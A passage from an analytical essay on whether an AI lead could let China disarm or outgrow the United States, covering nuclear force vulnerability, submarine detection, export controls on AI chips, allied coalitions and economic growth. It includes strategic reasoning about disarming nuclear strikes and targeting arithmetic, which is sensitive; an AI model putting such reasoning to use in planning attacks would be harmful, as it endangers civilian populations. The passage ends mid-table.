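Nuclear deterrence is weaker on smaller matters. Few people would believe an American threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs, so China could still put economic pressure on the United States. But global dominance includes setting the terms of a rival's security, and a government might well risk nuclear war rather than accept those terms.

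China would have to disarm other nuclear powers besides the United States. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, France about 290 and India about 190. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times.

### What China would have to destroy

The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads. It deploys about 1,770 of them and keeps the rest in storage. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, give these figures for its long-range forces:

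| | Launchers | Deployed warheads | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 400 missiles in 450 silos | 400 | Hardened silos, and the option of launching before an attack arrives |
| Submarines | 14, with eight to ten usually at sea | about 970 | Hiding in the ocean |
| Bombers | about 60 | about 300 | Taking off in time and spreading out to more airfields |

China can see where the silos are, but it would need many warheads to destroy them. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that an attacker would have to use a nearly prohibitive share of its best weapons on the silos. Suppose China aimed two warheads at each silo in case one failed. It would have to attack all 450, because it could not be sure which 50 were empty. That would take 900 warheads, and China has about 620. Its missiles would also take around half an hour to arrive, during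 which the United States could launch its own.

Four to six American missile submarines are usually in port, where China could destroy them fairly easily. The ones at sea are much harder to destroy. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads on average, and its missiles can fly more than 7,500 miles. A submarine just off the coast of Washington state is about 5,400 miles from Beijing, so it could attack China from there.

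The US Navy plans to start retiring its present ballistic missile submarines in 2027, but the first of 12 replacements, the Columbia class, is 17 months late and might not begin patrols by 2031 as planned. The number of operational submarines could fall below 12 for about three years in the next decade. The new submarines will be considerably quieter, which should make up for some of the loss.

### How to read China's nuclear expansion

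China had about 290 warheads in 2019. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had 620 in January 2026, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600. China has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields since 2020 and had loaded more than 100 of them by 2025. The US Department of Defense expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030.

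*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue for a more defensive explanation of the buildup than that of some American officials and analysts, who think China wants parity with the United States or wants to use nuclear threats against its neighbours. In the 1980s China built a force that could retaliate against Soviet cities, and stopped once it had enough. Almost none of that force could reach the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. They worried that a counterforce strike, meaning an attack on the nuclear weapons themselves, could destroy most of their small arsenal and that American missile defences could stop the rest. According to Zhang, China settled the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

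The way China deploys its weapons mostly fits this explanation. It stores the great majority of its warheads apart from their missiles, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack, though China could change this in a crisis. It also appears not to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silos, although it has had the technology for decades. With one warhead each, 320 missiles could not target all 450 American silos.

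These facts are less useful for predicting what China will do later. Zhang estimates in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (2026) that China has roughly doubled its capacity to enrich uranium since 2020, probably in part for weapons. It could therefore build a larger force if it wanted one. Zhang still considers parity with the United States out of reach, and thinks the size of the buildup will depend heavily on American missile defences and counterforce weapons.

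In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) puts more weight on misperception than on either side's strategy. If he is right, China might see its silos as insurance while the United States sees them as preparation for an attack, and both might keep building weapons.

Whatever China's motives, its nuclear arsenal could deter the United States from escalating a regional war. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, President Eisenhower said publicly that the United States could use nuclear weapons like any other ammunition. China had no way to retaliate then. A president who made that threat today would risk American cities, so China can fight near Taiwan with less fear of American escalation.

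To deter the United States, China needs only some of its nuclear weapons to survive an attack, which it can achieve without leading in AI. Disarming the United States is much harder because almost every American weapon would have to fail. The expansion of China's arsenal so far has brought it much closer to a reliable deterrent than to being able to disarm the United States.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

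The most direct way to defeat a second strike is to destroy the weapons before the other side can use them. American missile submarines would be the hardest targets for China. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but the water distorts it and modern submarines are very quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

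AI could help China find American missile submarines by combining many weak clues, such as sonar recordings, magnetic sensor readings, and satellite radar images that might show a faint wake on the surface. It could also direct large numbers of underwater drones. But the United States could respond by jamming, by using decoys that play recordings of submarines, or by sabotaging sensors on the seabed. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

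The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. China's submarines face a similar problem with the first island chain, but American ones sail more or less straight into the open ocean.

To find American missile submarines, China would have to search the eastern Pacific and the Atlantic, thousands of miles from its two overseas bases. Its navy has long been weak at anti-submarine warfare. Better AI could partly make up for a lack of skilled sonar operators, but it would need good data to learn from, and China presumably has few recordings of these submarines because its vessels rarely get near them. Even after finding a submarine, China would need a weapon that could reach it before it moved away.

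Mobile missile launchers are easier for AI to find. They are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide in tunnels or under camouflage. States have many pictures of them to train AI on, some from military parades, and AI can search satellite images far faster than human analysts. The defender can hang netting over roads, put out dummy trucks, or move its launchers at night and in cloudy weather, though radar satellites can see through darkness and cloud.

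The United States has no mobile launchers of this kind, so much of the published debate, which concerns American attacks on China or Russia, does not apply to a Chinese attack on the United States. Mobile launchers still matter for global dominance because Russia has them, and China would have to find every one across a country of 6.6 million square miles.

The most worrying possibility is that AI advances submarine detection so quickly that submarines become obsolete during their working lives. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues suppose that AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. Before the last Columbia-class submarine went on its first patrol, sensors would already be 50 years more advanced than those planners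 had expected it to face at the end of its life.

This is a thought experiment, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. A century of research might run into physical limits, and some of it would go into making submarines harder to find. But the paper identifies a real difference in pace. A navy can install new software in weeks, while a submarine takes a decade to design and build. The United States could change its patrol routes and decoys much faster than it could build new submarines.

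In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that upgrades to existing weapons could keep up. They recommend preparing a wide variety of ways to retaliate, including weapons that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough would defeat all of them. They admit that this could start an arms race.

### Cutting the chain of command

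China could also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help China track airborne command posts or aim weapons at satellites. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess.

The United States can send the same order in several ways, using different frequencies and software. China could not test its malware on the real networks, because if the malware were discovered, it might look like the start of a nuclear attack. China would have to test it on a model instead, and the United States keeps those networks secret. Some of the world's command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a bomb to reach even with the help of AI.

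A successful cyberattack would probably delay a launch. That could be disastrous for missiles in silos, which might have only half an hour to launch. It would matter much less for submarines, whose patrols last 77 days on average. A crew that lost contact with Washington for a day would still have its missiles when contact returned.

Britain has prepared for the loss of its government. Each of its missile submarines carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The United States has no publicly known equivalent, so it depends more on its airborne command posts and their radios.

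The United States' own reliance on AI could create new weaknesses. Kristensen and Korda think nuclear powers now use AI mainly for support tasks such as maintenance and training. If the United States used AI to judge whether an attack was under way, China might gain an advantage by feeding the system false data.

### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence would let China attack without finding every American weapon, because China could shoot down some of the warheads launched in retaliation. But interceptors have to hit warheads moving through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually among decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

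AI could help a defender tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design lighter interceptors. The attacker can make this harder by running misleading missile tests, so that the defender trains its AI on bad data. China has tested interceptors but has no nationwide defence against long-range missiles, and building one would take many years.

The required success rate is extremely high. Suppose one American submarine fires 90 warheads and China has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of them is

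$$0.99^{90} \approx 0.40.$$

At least one warhead would get through about 60 per cent of the time. The United States could also launch cruise missiles from any surviving bombers. The missiles fly low through the atmosphere, where interceptors designed for space could not reach them.

### Whether cheap engineering could reverse the odds

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably hold, because defenders have many countermeasures and the attacker has to get everything right at once. Pimpale (2026) is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that cost, more than physics, has made disarming strikes impractical. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing weapons, and make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI.

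The leading country could then afford several enormous projects at once. Large groups of satellites with radar and lasers would search the oceans, and underwater drones would follow the submarines they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads to destroy silos. This would reduce the deaths from an attack from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which might weaken its leaders' moral resistance to ordering one.

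Pimpale's main concept is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the cost advantage. The defender would have it if the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold saving he predicts would only bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

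His evidence for the saving comes from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything but production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. To get to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

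Pimpale expects some of that too, because production includes engineers' work and expensive components. A device that satellites use to navigate by the stars can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. But much of the difference is the cost of design and testing, divided among a few units. A country building tens of thousands of interceptors would divide that cost among far more units even without AI, so AI would save it less on each one.

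Pimpale's examples mostly have the United States as the leader. If China led instead, it could build hardware in bulk more easily because it has far more factories, and it would have no American mobile launchers to find. Satellites could also search distant oceans without overseas bases, the lack of which is one of China's biggest disadvantages. But Pimpale expects that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously, and China would have to keep them working on the far side of the Pacific and in the Atlantic. The United States has also put far more mass into orbit than China in recent years.

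A lead of months would be too short for such projects or for most new weapons. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the lead lasts for years or keeps growing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, so the disagreement is largely about the size of the lead.

The United States could respond by expanding its forces, although Pimpale warns that this might cost more than China would have to spend to keep up. The quickest step would be to load several hundred stored warheads onto existing missiles, which the United States has been free to do since its last arms treaty with Russia expired in February 2026. This would make each surviving submarine more dangerous, but it would not give China more submarines to find. Pimpale also discusses sabotage of the leading country's AI and negotiated limits on satellites or interceptors. A treaty would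 be hard to get because the leading country would give up an advantage for little in return.

### The arithmetic of finding every submarine

Suppose ten American submarines are at sea and China has the same chance $p$ of finding each one. If the searches are independent, its chance of finding all ten is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Average number missed |
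|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

China would then have to destroy the submarines. If it had a 95 per cent chance of finding each one and a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one it found, its chance of sinking all ten would be only about 36 per cent.

A single surviving submarine would carry about 90 warheads, enough to strike each of China's 90 largest cities. Most submarine warheads have a yield of either 90 or 455 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A 90-kiloton warhead is about six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

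The searches would probably not be independent, because a breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine and a good American countermeasure might hide them all. If China has a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding all ten is between 50 and 95 per cent, however the searches are related. It reaches 95 per cent only if China finds either all of the submarines or none, which would leave a 5 per cent chance of missing the entire fleet, with about 900 warheads on board.

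Strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of it is of little use if the rest can still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. China might think similarly, and its threats could become somewhat more believable if it could reduce its losses. But if China destroyed nine of the ten submarines, the last one could still kill tens of millions of people.

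### Trusting a system that nobody can test

Lalwani asks what an American president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A Chinese leader who was told the same about American weapons would face the same problem. China could test parts of the system, perhaps by following one submarine for a week, but it could not rehearse an attack on the whole American force. The United States might also have noticed the surveillance and started feeding it false signals. A leader who knew that the PLA had falsified training certificates and maintenance records would have more reason for doubt.

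A China with an enormous lead in AI would also have little reason to risk its cities by attacking, because it could expect to grow richer and stronger without a war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want another war and doubted that the public would accept one.

Pimpale thinks that the ability to disarm a rival would bring enormous leverage even if nobody used it. That leverage depends on the rival believing that the ability exists. If China proved that it could track American submarines, it would reveal something about its method, and the United States could start looking for a countermeasure. But if China kept the method secret, the United States might not believe the threat. Brendan Green and the political scientist Austin Long discuss this dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), using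 Cold War cases such as the American tracking of Soviet submarines.

### The danger of feeling vulnerable

American leaders might also believe that their weapons were vulnerable when they were not. They could then rely more on launching missiles as soon as sensors appeared to detect an attack, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch if communications failed. Both measures would make retaliation more certain but also make accidental war more likely. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. With less time or stricter orders, he might have treated it as real.

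The risk would be greatest if AI were improving faster than armed forces could adapt. Winter-Levy points out that a country might get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without anyone else noticing. The United States could not rule out such a breakthrough in China, so it might prepare for one that had not happened. China may have already reacted in a similar way to the United States, if Zhang is right that it built its new silos mainly out of fear of American counterforce weapons.

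### Whether US allies would build their own weapons

American nuclear weapons also protect about 30 allies, and this protection would weaken before the United States lost its ability to defend itself. In 1961, a year after France tested its first bomb, Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. If China could intercept or destroy many American weapons, leaders in Tokyo and Seoul might ask whether Washington would risk the rest of its force for them. *U.S. Future Options for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (2026), from the Geneva Graduate Institute and MIT, already lists "anxious allies" among the features of a new nuclear age.

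In January 2023, South Korea's president raised the possibility of building nuclear weapons. Three months later, the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to build them. This suggests that reassurance can dissuade allies from building nuclear weapons, but it would be harder to provide if American forces looked vulnerable. Kristensen and Korda say Britain and France are likely to enlarge their nuclear stockpiles.

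New nuclear arsenals in Japan or South Korea would make it harder for China to dominate the world, because it would have to disarm more countries. These arsenals might not be very secure at first, since both countries are small and close to China, and Chinese satellites and missiles could threaten any weapons on land. Submarines would be safer, and South Korea already has some that can launch conventional ballistic missiles. The most dangerous period would probably come before the first weapons were ready, when China might attack to stop the programme and the United States would have to decide whether to defend an ally that had stopped trusting it.

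## The economic and computing weight of the United States and its allies

US-aligned states have non-nuclear ways of resisting China. Together they are much richer than China and own most of the world's AI chips. These advantages would matter less if China had overtaken those states in chips on its way to the lead, or if the states could not act together.

### Output, factories and electricity

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world to produce just over $128 trillion of goods and services in 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the IMF's forecasts for the two largest economies: $32.64 trillion for the United States (about 25 per cent of the total) and $21.55 trillion for China (about 17 per cent). US-aligned states together produce about 55 per cent of world output.

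These figures convert currencies at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) instead adjusts for price differences between countries, such as a haircut or a flat costing less in China than in the United States. Statistics Times (2026), using slightly older IMF forecasts, puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China at market rates and China $11.7 trillion ahead at PPP. At PPP, China produces about 20 per cent of world output, the United States 15 per cent and US-aligned states together 39 per cent.

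PPP is the better guide to how many soldiers China can pay or how many shipyards it can build, because it pays for both at Chinese prices. Market prices matter more for what it buys abroad, such as oil and chipmaking machines, but GDP measured this way also shifts with exchange rates. According to 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), Japan's GDP may fall from fourth to sixth in the world next year, behind India and Britain, even though the IMF expects its economy to grow. The Chinese news service attributes the fall to the weak yen as well as slow growth and an ageing population.

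China is strongest in industry. It accounts for close to 30 per cent of world manufacturing, compared with about 17 per cent for the United States, though US-aligned states together account for about 45 per cent. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, and roughly as much as all US-aligned states combined.

Electricity is unlikely to hold back Chinese AI soon. The consultancy BCG puts China's data centres at 31 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with more than 50 in the United States and 12 in the European Union. Even if China's data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 270 terawatt-hours, less than 3 per cent of the country's electricity. The equivalent for the United States is about 10 per cent. China could power many more data centres, but it doesn't have the chips to fill them.

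### Who has the chips and who makes them

BCG cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China. The largest American technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested $63 billion, so the gap in installed chips is probably growing.

The best-known figures for annual production come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). McGuire multiplied the number of chips Huawei and Nvidia were likely to make by each chip's advertised processing performance. The table gives the case more favourable to Huawei, which assumes twice as many Huawei chips as the highest public estimate for 2025.

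| Year | Huawei AI chips | Nvidia AI chips | Huawei's total performance as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

Huawei makes more chips each year, but its share falls because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. In 2026 Huawei would make about 30 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but the average Huawei chip would be only about a seventh as powerful. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips and its share drops to 1 per cent in 2027.

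Anthropic cites the 4 and 2 per cent figures to argue for tighter export controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. It doesn't mention that the figures come from the more favourable case, so on this point it is, if anything, generous to Huawei. McGuire also opposes looser controls, but the assumptions behind the figures are public and easy to check.

The study's main limitation is that it compares only two companies. Adding others would probably favour the United States, because Google's chips alone had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025. Huawei's output seems to be within McGuire's range. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its new 950PR chips this year, while McGuire's two cases assumed 500,000 and 1 million chips of that generation.

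US-aligned states and Taiwan lead at every important stage of production:

| Stage | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) | Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as powerful as Nvidia's in late 2025 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | A laboratory prototype of the most advanced type of machine, probably years from commercial use |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometres, a process Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020 |
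| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Cannot yet make it in large quantities |

Weakness at one stage of chipmaking can waste progress at another. McGuire describes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, in 2025. Its best chips use two dies each, so that would be enough for about 750,000 of them. But Huawei would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips because it lacked memory. Many of the dies in its chips may also have come from TSMC rather than Chinese manufacturers, since TSMC made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules.

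### Export controls at the end of 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 and restricted sales of the machines used to make advanced chips. It extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. A year later President Trump loosened the rules by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China.

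Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export-control agency, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Chinese policy is part of the reason. BCG says Beijing has not let large companies such as ByteDance use the chips, and Beijing requires state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones.

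Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed in May that exporters needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, but this did not cover renting. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Some rentals may still be allowed, because officials will decide case by case and the rule exempts the systems that shops and social media use to recommend products or posts.

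The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. Chip factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is exempt from controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Critics think the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Brookings describes how Huawei, after losing access to American technology, launched a phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points to this drive for self-sufficiency, as well as smuggling. Chan agrees that the controls may help Chinese chipmakers in the long run but thinks they have slowed Chinese AI so far. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of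 China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023.

That is real progress, but it came in a market where American rules largely keep out the best foreign chips. Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by printing each layer in several steps, which ruins more chips and raises costs. A phone maker can tolerate this more easily than an AI company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

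### Whether compute settles the matter

Chinese models are seven or eight months behind, and would be much further behind if compute alone determined capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. In May, the company had said that most gains historically came from using more compute. The two statements cover different periods, but Kaplan's is the better guide to current models.

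China could do a training run of $10^{26}$ operations on its own chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. According to McGuire, DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C chip performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. About 54,000 910Cs could finish the run in 90 days, and Huawei made perhaps 400,000 in 2025. This assumes that the chips work reliably in such large numbers, which is uncertain.

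Better algorithms also reduce the value of having more chips. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose China had the same algorithms as the United States but could use only an eighth as much compute. It would match an American result after $t$ years, where $6^t = 8$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 8}{\ln 6} \approx 1.2.$$

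That is about 14 months, twice the average lag that Epoch AI measures. The measured lag is shorter perhaps because Chinese companies also distil American models and rent American chips.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it also limits how many people and companies can use a model. But China may get more use out of each chip. BCG cites a projection that China would process more than half of the world's tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in the second quarter of 2026. A cheap model needs much less computing per token than a frontier model, so this doesn't mean that China would do half of the world's AI work.

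AI progress depends on researchers as well as chips. According to CFR, 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. It is therefore quite possible that China could take the lead through a better idea rather than more chips.

### What the shares would look like if China led

Today's shares of economic output and computing power partly explain why the United States leads in AI, so they could be misleading about a world in which China leads. How China got ahead would matter a lot.

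If a Chinese laboratory found a much better algorithm, American companies would still have about eight times as much computing power as Chinese companies. They could use that power once they found or copied the algorithm, so the Chinese lead would probably be short unless automated research widened it.

China might instead take the lead by obtaining far more chips. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia had exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would have had about 9 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's entire output that year. Huawei's output would have equalled 4 per cent in the favourable case, so the exports would have more than tripled China's new supply. China could also smuggle more chips, or learn to make its own lithography machines. By then the export controls would already have failed, and threatening to tighten them would have much less effect.

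The United States could also lose chips through a war over Taiwan, or build fewer data centres because of public opposition. In all these cases, total economic output would change more slowly than the balance of chips. The American side would probably still be much richer than China for some years after losing the lead in AI, unless AI made China's economy grow extremely fast.

### Whether the United States and its allies would act together

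The United States and its allies have coordinated on chipmaking machines. ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposes broader bans on chip sales, credits the Biden administration with getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of the most advanced equipment. But both countries introduced their rules in 2023, months after the American ones, and Chinese companies stockpiled machines. ASML still made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, mostly of older models. Anthropic considers those older machines, and the engineers who maintain them, a significant loophole.

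The history of such cooperation is mixed. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. Companies sometimes broke the rules, as in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments backed the contracts and he gave up within five months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, by contrast, Western countries and Japan froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days, and South Korea and Taiwan joined them in restricting chip exports to Russia.

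Allies seem to cooperate best when they feel threatened themselves and the cost falls on only a few companies. Lithography restrictions meet the second condition unusually well because their cost falls mainly on ASML. Chip rentals are harder to restrict because data centres are spread across dozens of countries, and one uncooperative government could be enough to create a way around the restrictions.

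The United States has also given its partners reasons to rely on it less. In 2025 it agreed deals that left tariffs of 15 per cent on most goods from the European Union, Japan and South Korea. BCG reports that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new Mythos model, with no exception for allies. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Thailand, a treaty ally, is one of the five countries that now need licences. Singapore, another of the five, is reviewing what the rule means for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

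Washington is divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. On the day the rule took effect, Trump was in Shenzhen for his third summit with Xi this year. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump called Xi a friend, that China has threatened countermeasures over the rule, and that the trade truce needs extending by 10 January. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

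Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin for more than an hour that day. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) suggests the meeting could be a turning point or just a photo opportunity. Allies who suspect that Washington will make a deal with Beijing without them have a reason to make their own deal with Beijing first.

A Chinese lead in AI would probably make it easier for the allies to agree on chips and military technology, out of fear of China. But they would probably be less willing to keep Chinese models out of their own industries. If those models were the best available, a German carmaker that had to use American ones would be at a disadvantage, and its government might not want to impose that requirement.

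### Adding up the coalition

The table adds up the economies of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia in 2026. The figures are approximate and leave out smaller partners.

| Coalition | Output at market prices | Share of world | Compared with China | Share at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | $71 trillion | 55% | 3.3 times | 39% |
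| Without Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $64 trillion | 50% | 3 times | 33% |
| Without the EU and Britain | $44 trillion | 35% | 2.1 times | 23% |
| Without either group | $37 trillion | 29% | 1.7 times | 17% |
| United States alone | $33 trillion | 25% | 1.5 times | 15% |
| China | $22 trillion | 17% | 1 | 20% |

By output alone, Europe is by far the most important partner. Without Europe, the coalition's economy would be only slightly larger than China's at purchasing power parity, and it would be smaller if the Asian members left too. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan add just 6 per cent of world output at market prices. But without them the United States would lose the factories that make most of its AI chips, two of the three main memory companies and many essential chemicals. It would also have far fewer bases near China.

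European governments could stay neutral in a war over Taiwan and still block exports of lithography machines to China. The coalition would then be much weaker in a trade war but would keep one of its most effective restrictions.

### Whether China could build a bloc of its own

China already has partners that share its opposition to American power. Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and a few smaller neighbours would add nearly $4 trillion to its output, bringing the total to about 20 per cent of world output at market prices. Russia would also bring oil, food and a very large nuclear arsenal.

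China might attract many more countries through trade. BCG counts 78 countries in the Global South whose main trading partner is China, about 50 per cent more than in 2015. If Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Egypt joined the first group, the bloc would reach 25 per cent of world output at market prices, or about a third at PPP. If India joined too, the PPP share would rise to roughly 42 per cent, more than the American coalition's.

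India is unlikely to join, given its border dispute with China. Most of the others trade with both sides and would lose a lot by choosing one. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is a member of BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes China and Russia, but the United States planned to sell it 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2025. McGuire calculates that those chips had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year, even in the case favourable to Huawei.

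None of China's likely partners could replace ASML or the South Korean memory makers, so a Chinese bloc would add markets, energy and raw materials but very little computing power. China also has few chips to offer its partners. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China. If China led in AI and had plenty of chips, it would be a more attractive partner, especially for countries that Washington had cut off or threatened with restrictions.

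## Economic growth fast enough to outweigh the rest of the world

The United States and its allies together produce more than three times as much as China. In August 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described how the leading country in AI might overcome a gap like this. It would grow faster than everyone else until it produced over 99 per cent of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. Most of his examples have the United States in the lead, but the same reasoning applies to China.

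### How an early lead could widen

A country can turn extra output into more machines fairly quickly, but not into more workers. Machines become less useful when there aren't enough people to run them, which is one reason rich economies grow slowly. Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that people do. A country could then use its output to add labour as well as machines. Robots would build factories, the factories would build more robots, and the larger economy would also pay for more research. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew, which he calls superexponential growth.

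Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio of output forever. Davidson illustrates the alternative with a hyperbolic equation:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is the time in years and $k$ sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is $kY(t)$, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose $k = 0.001$ and two countries start with outputs of 20 and 10. The larger initially grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent.

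| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
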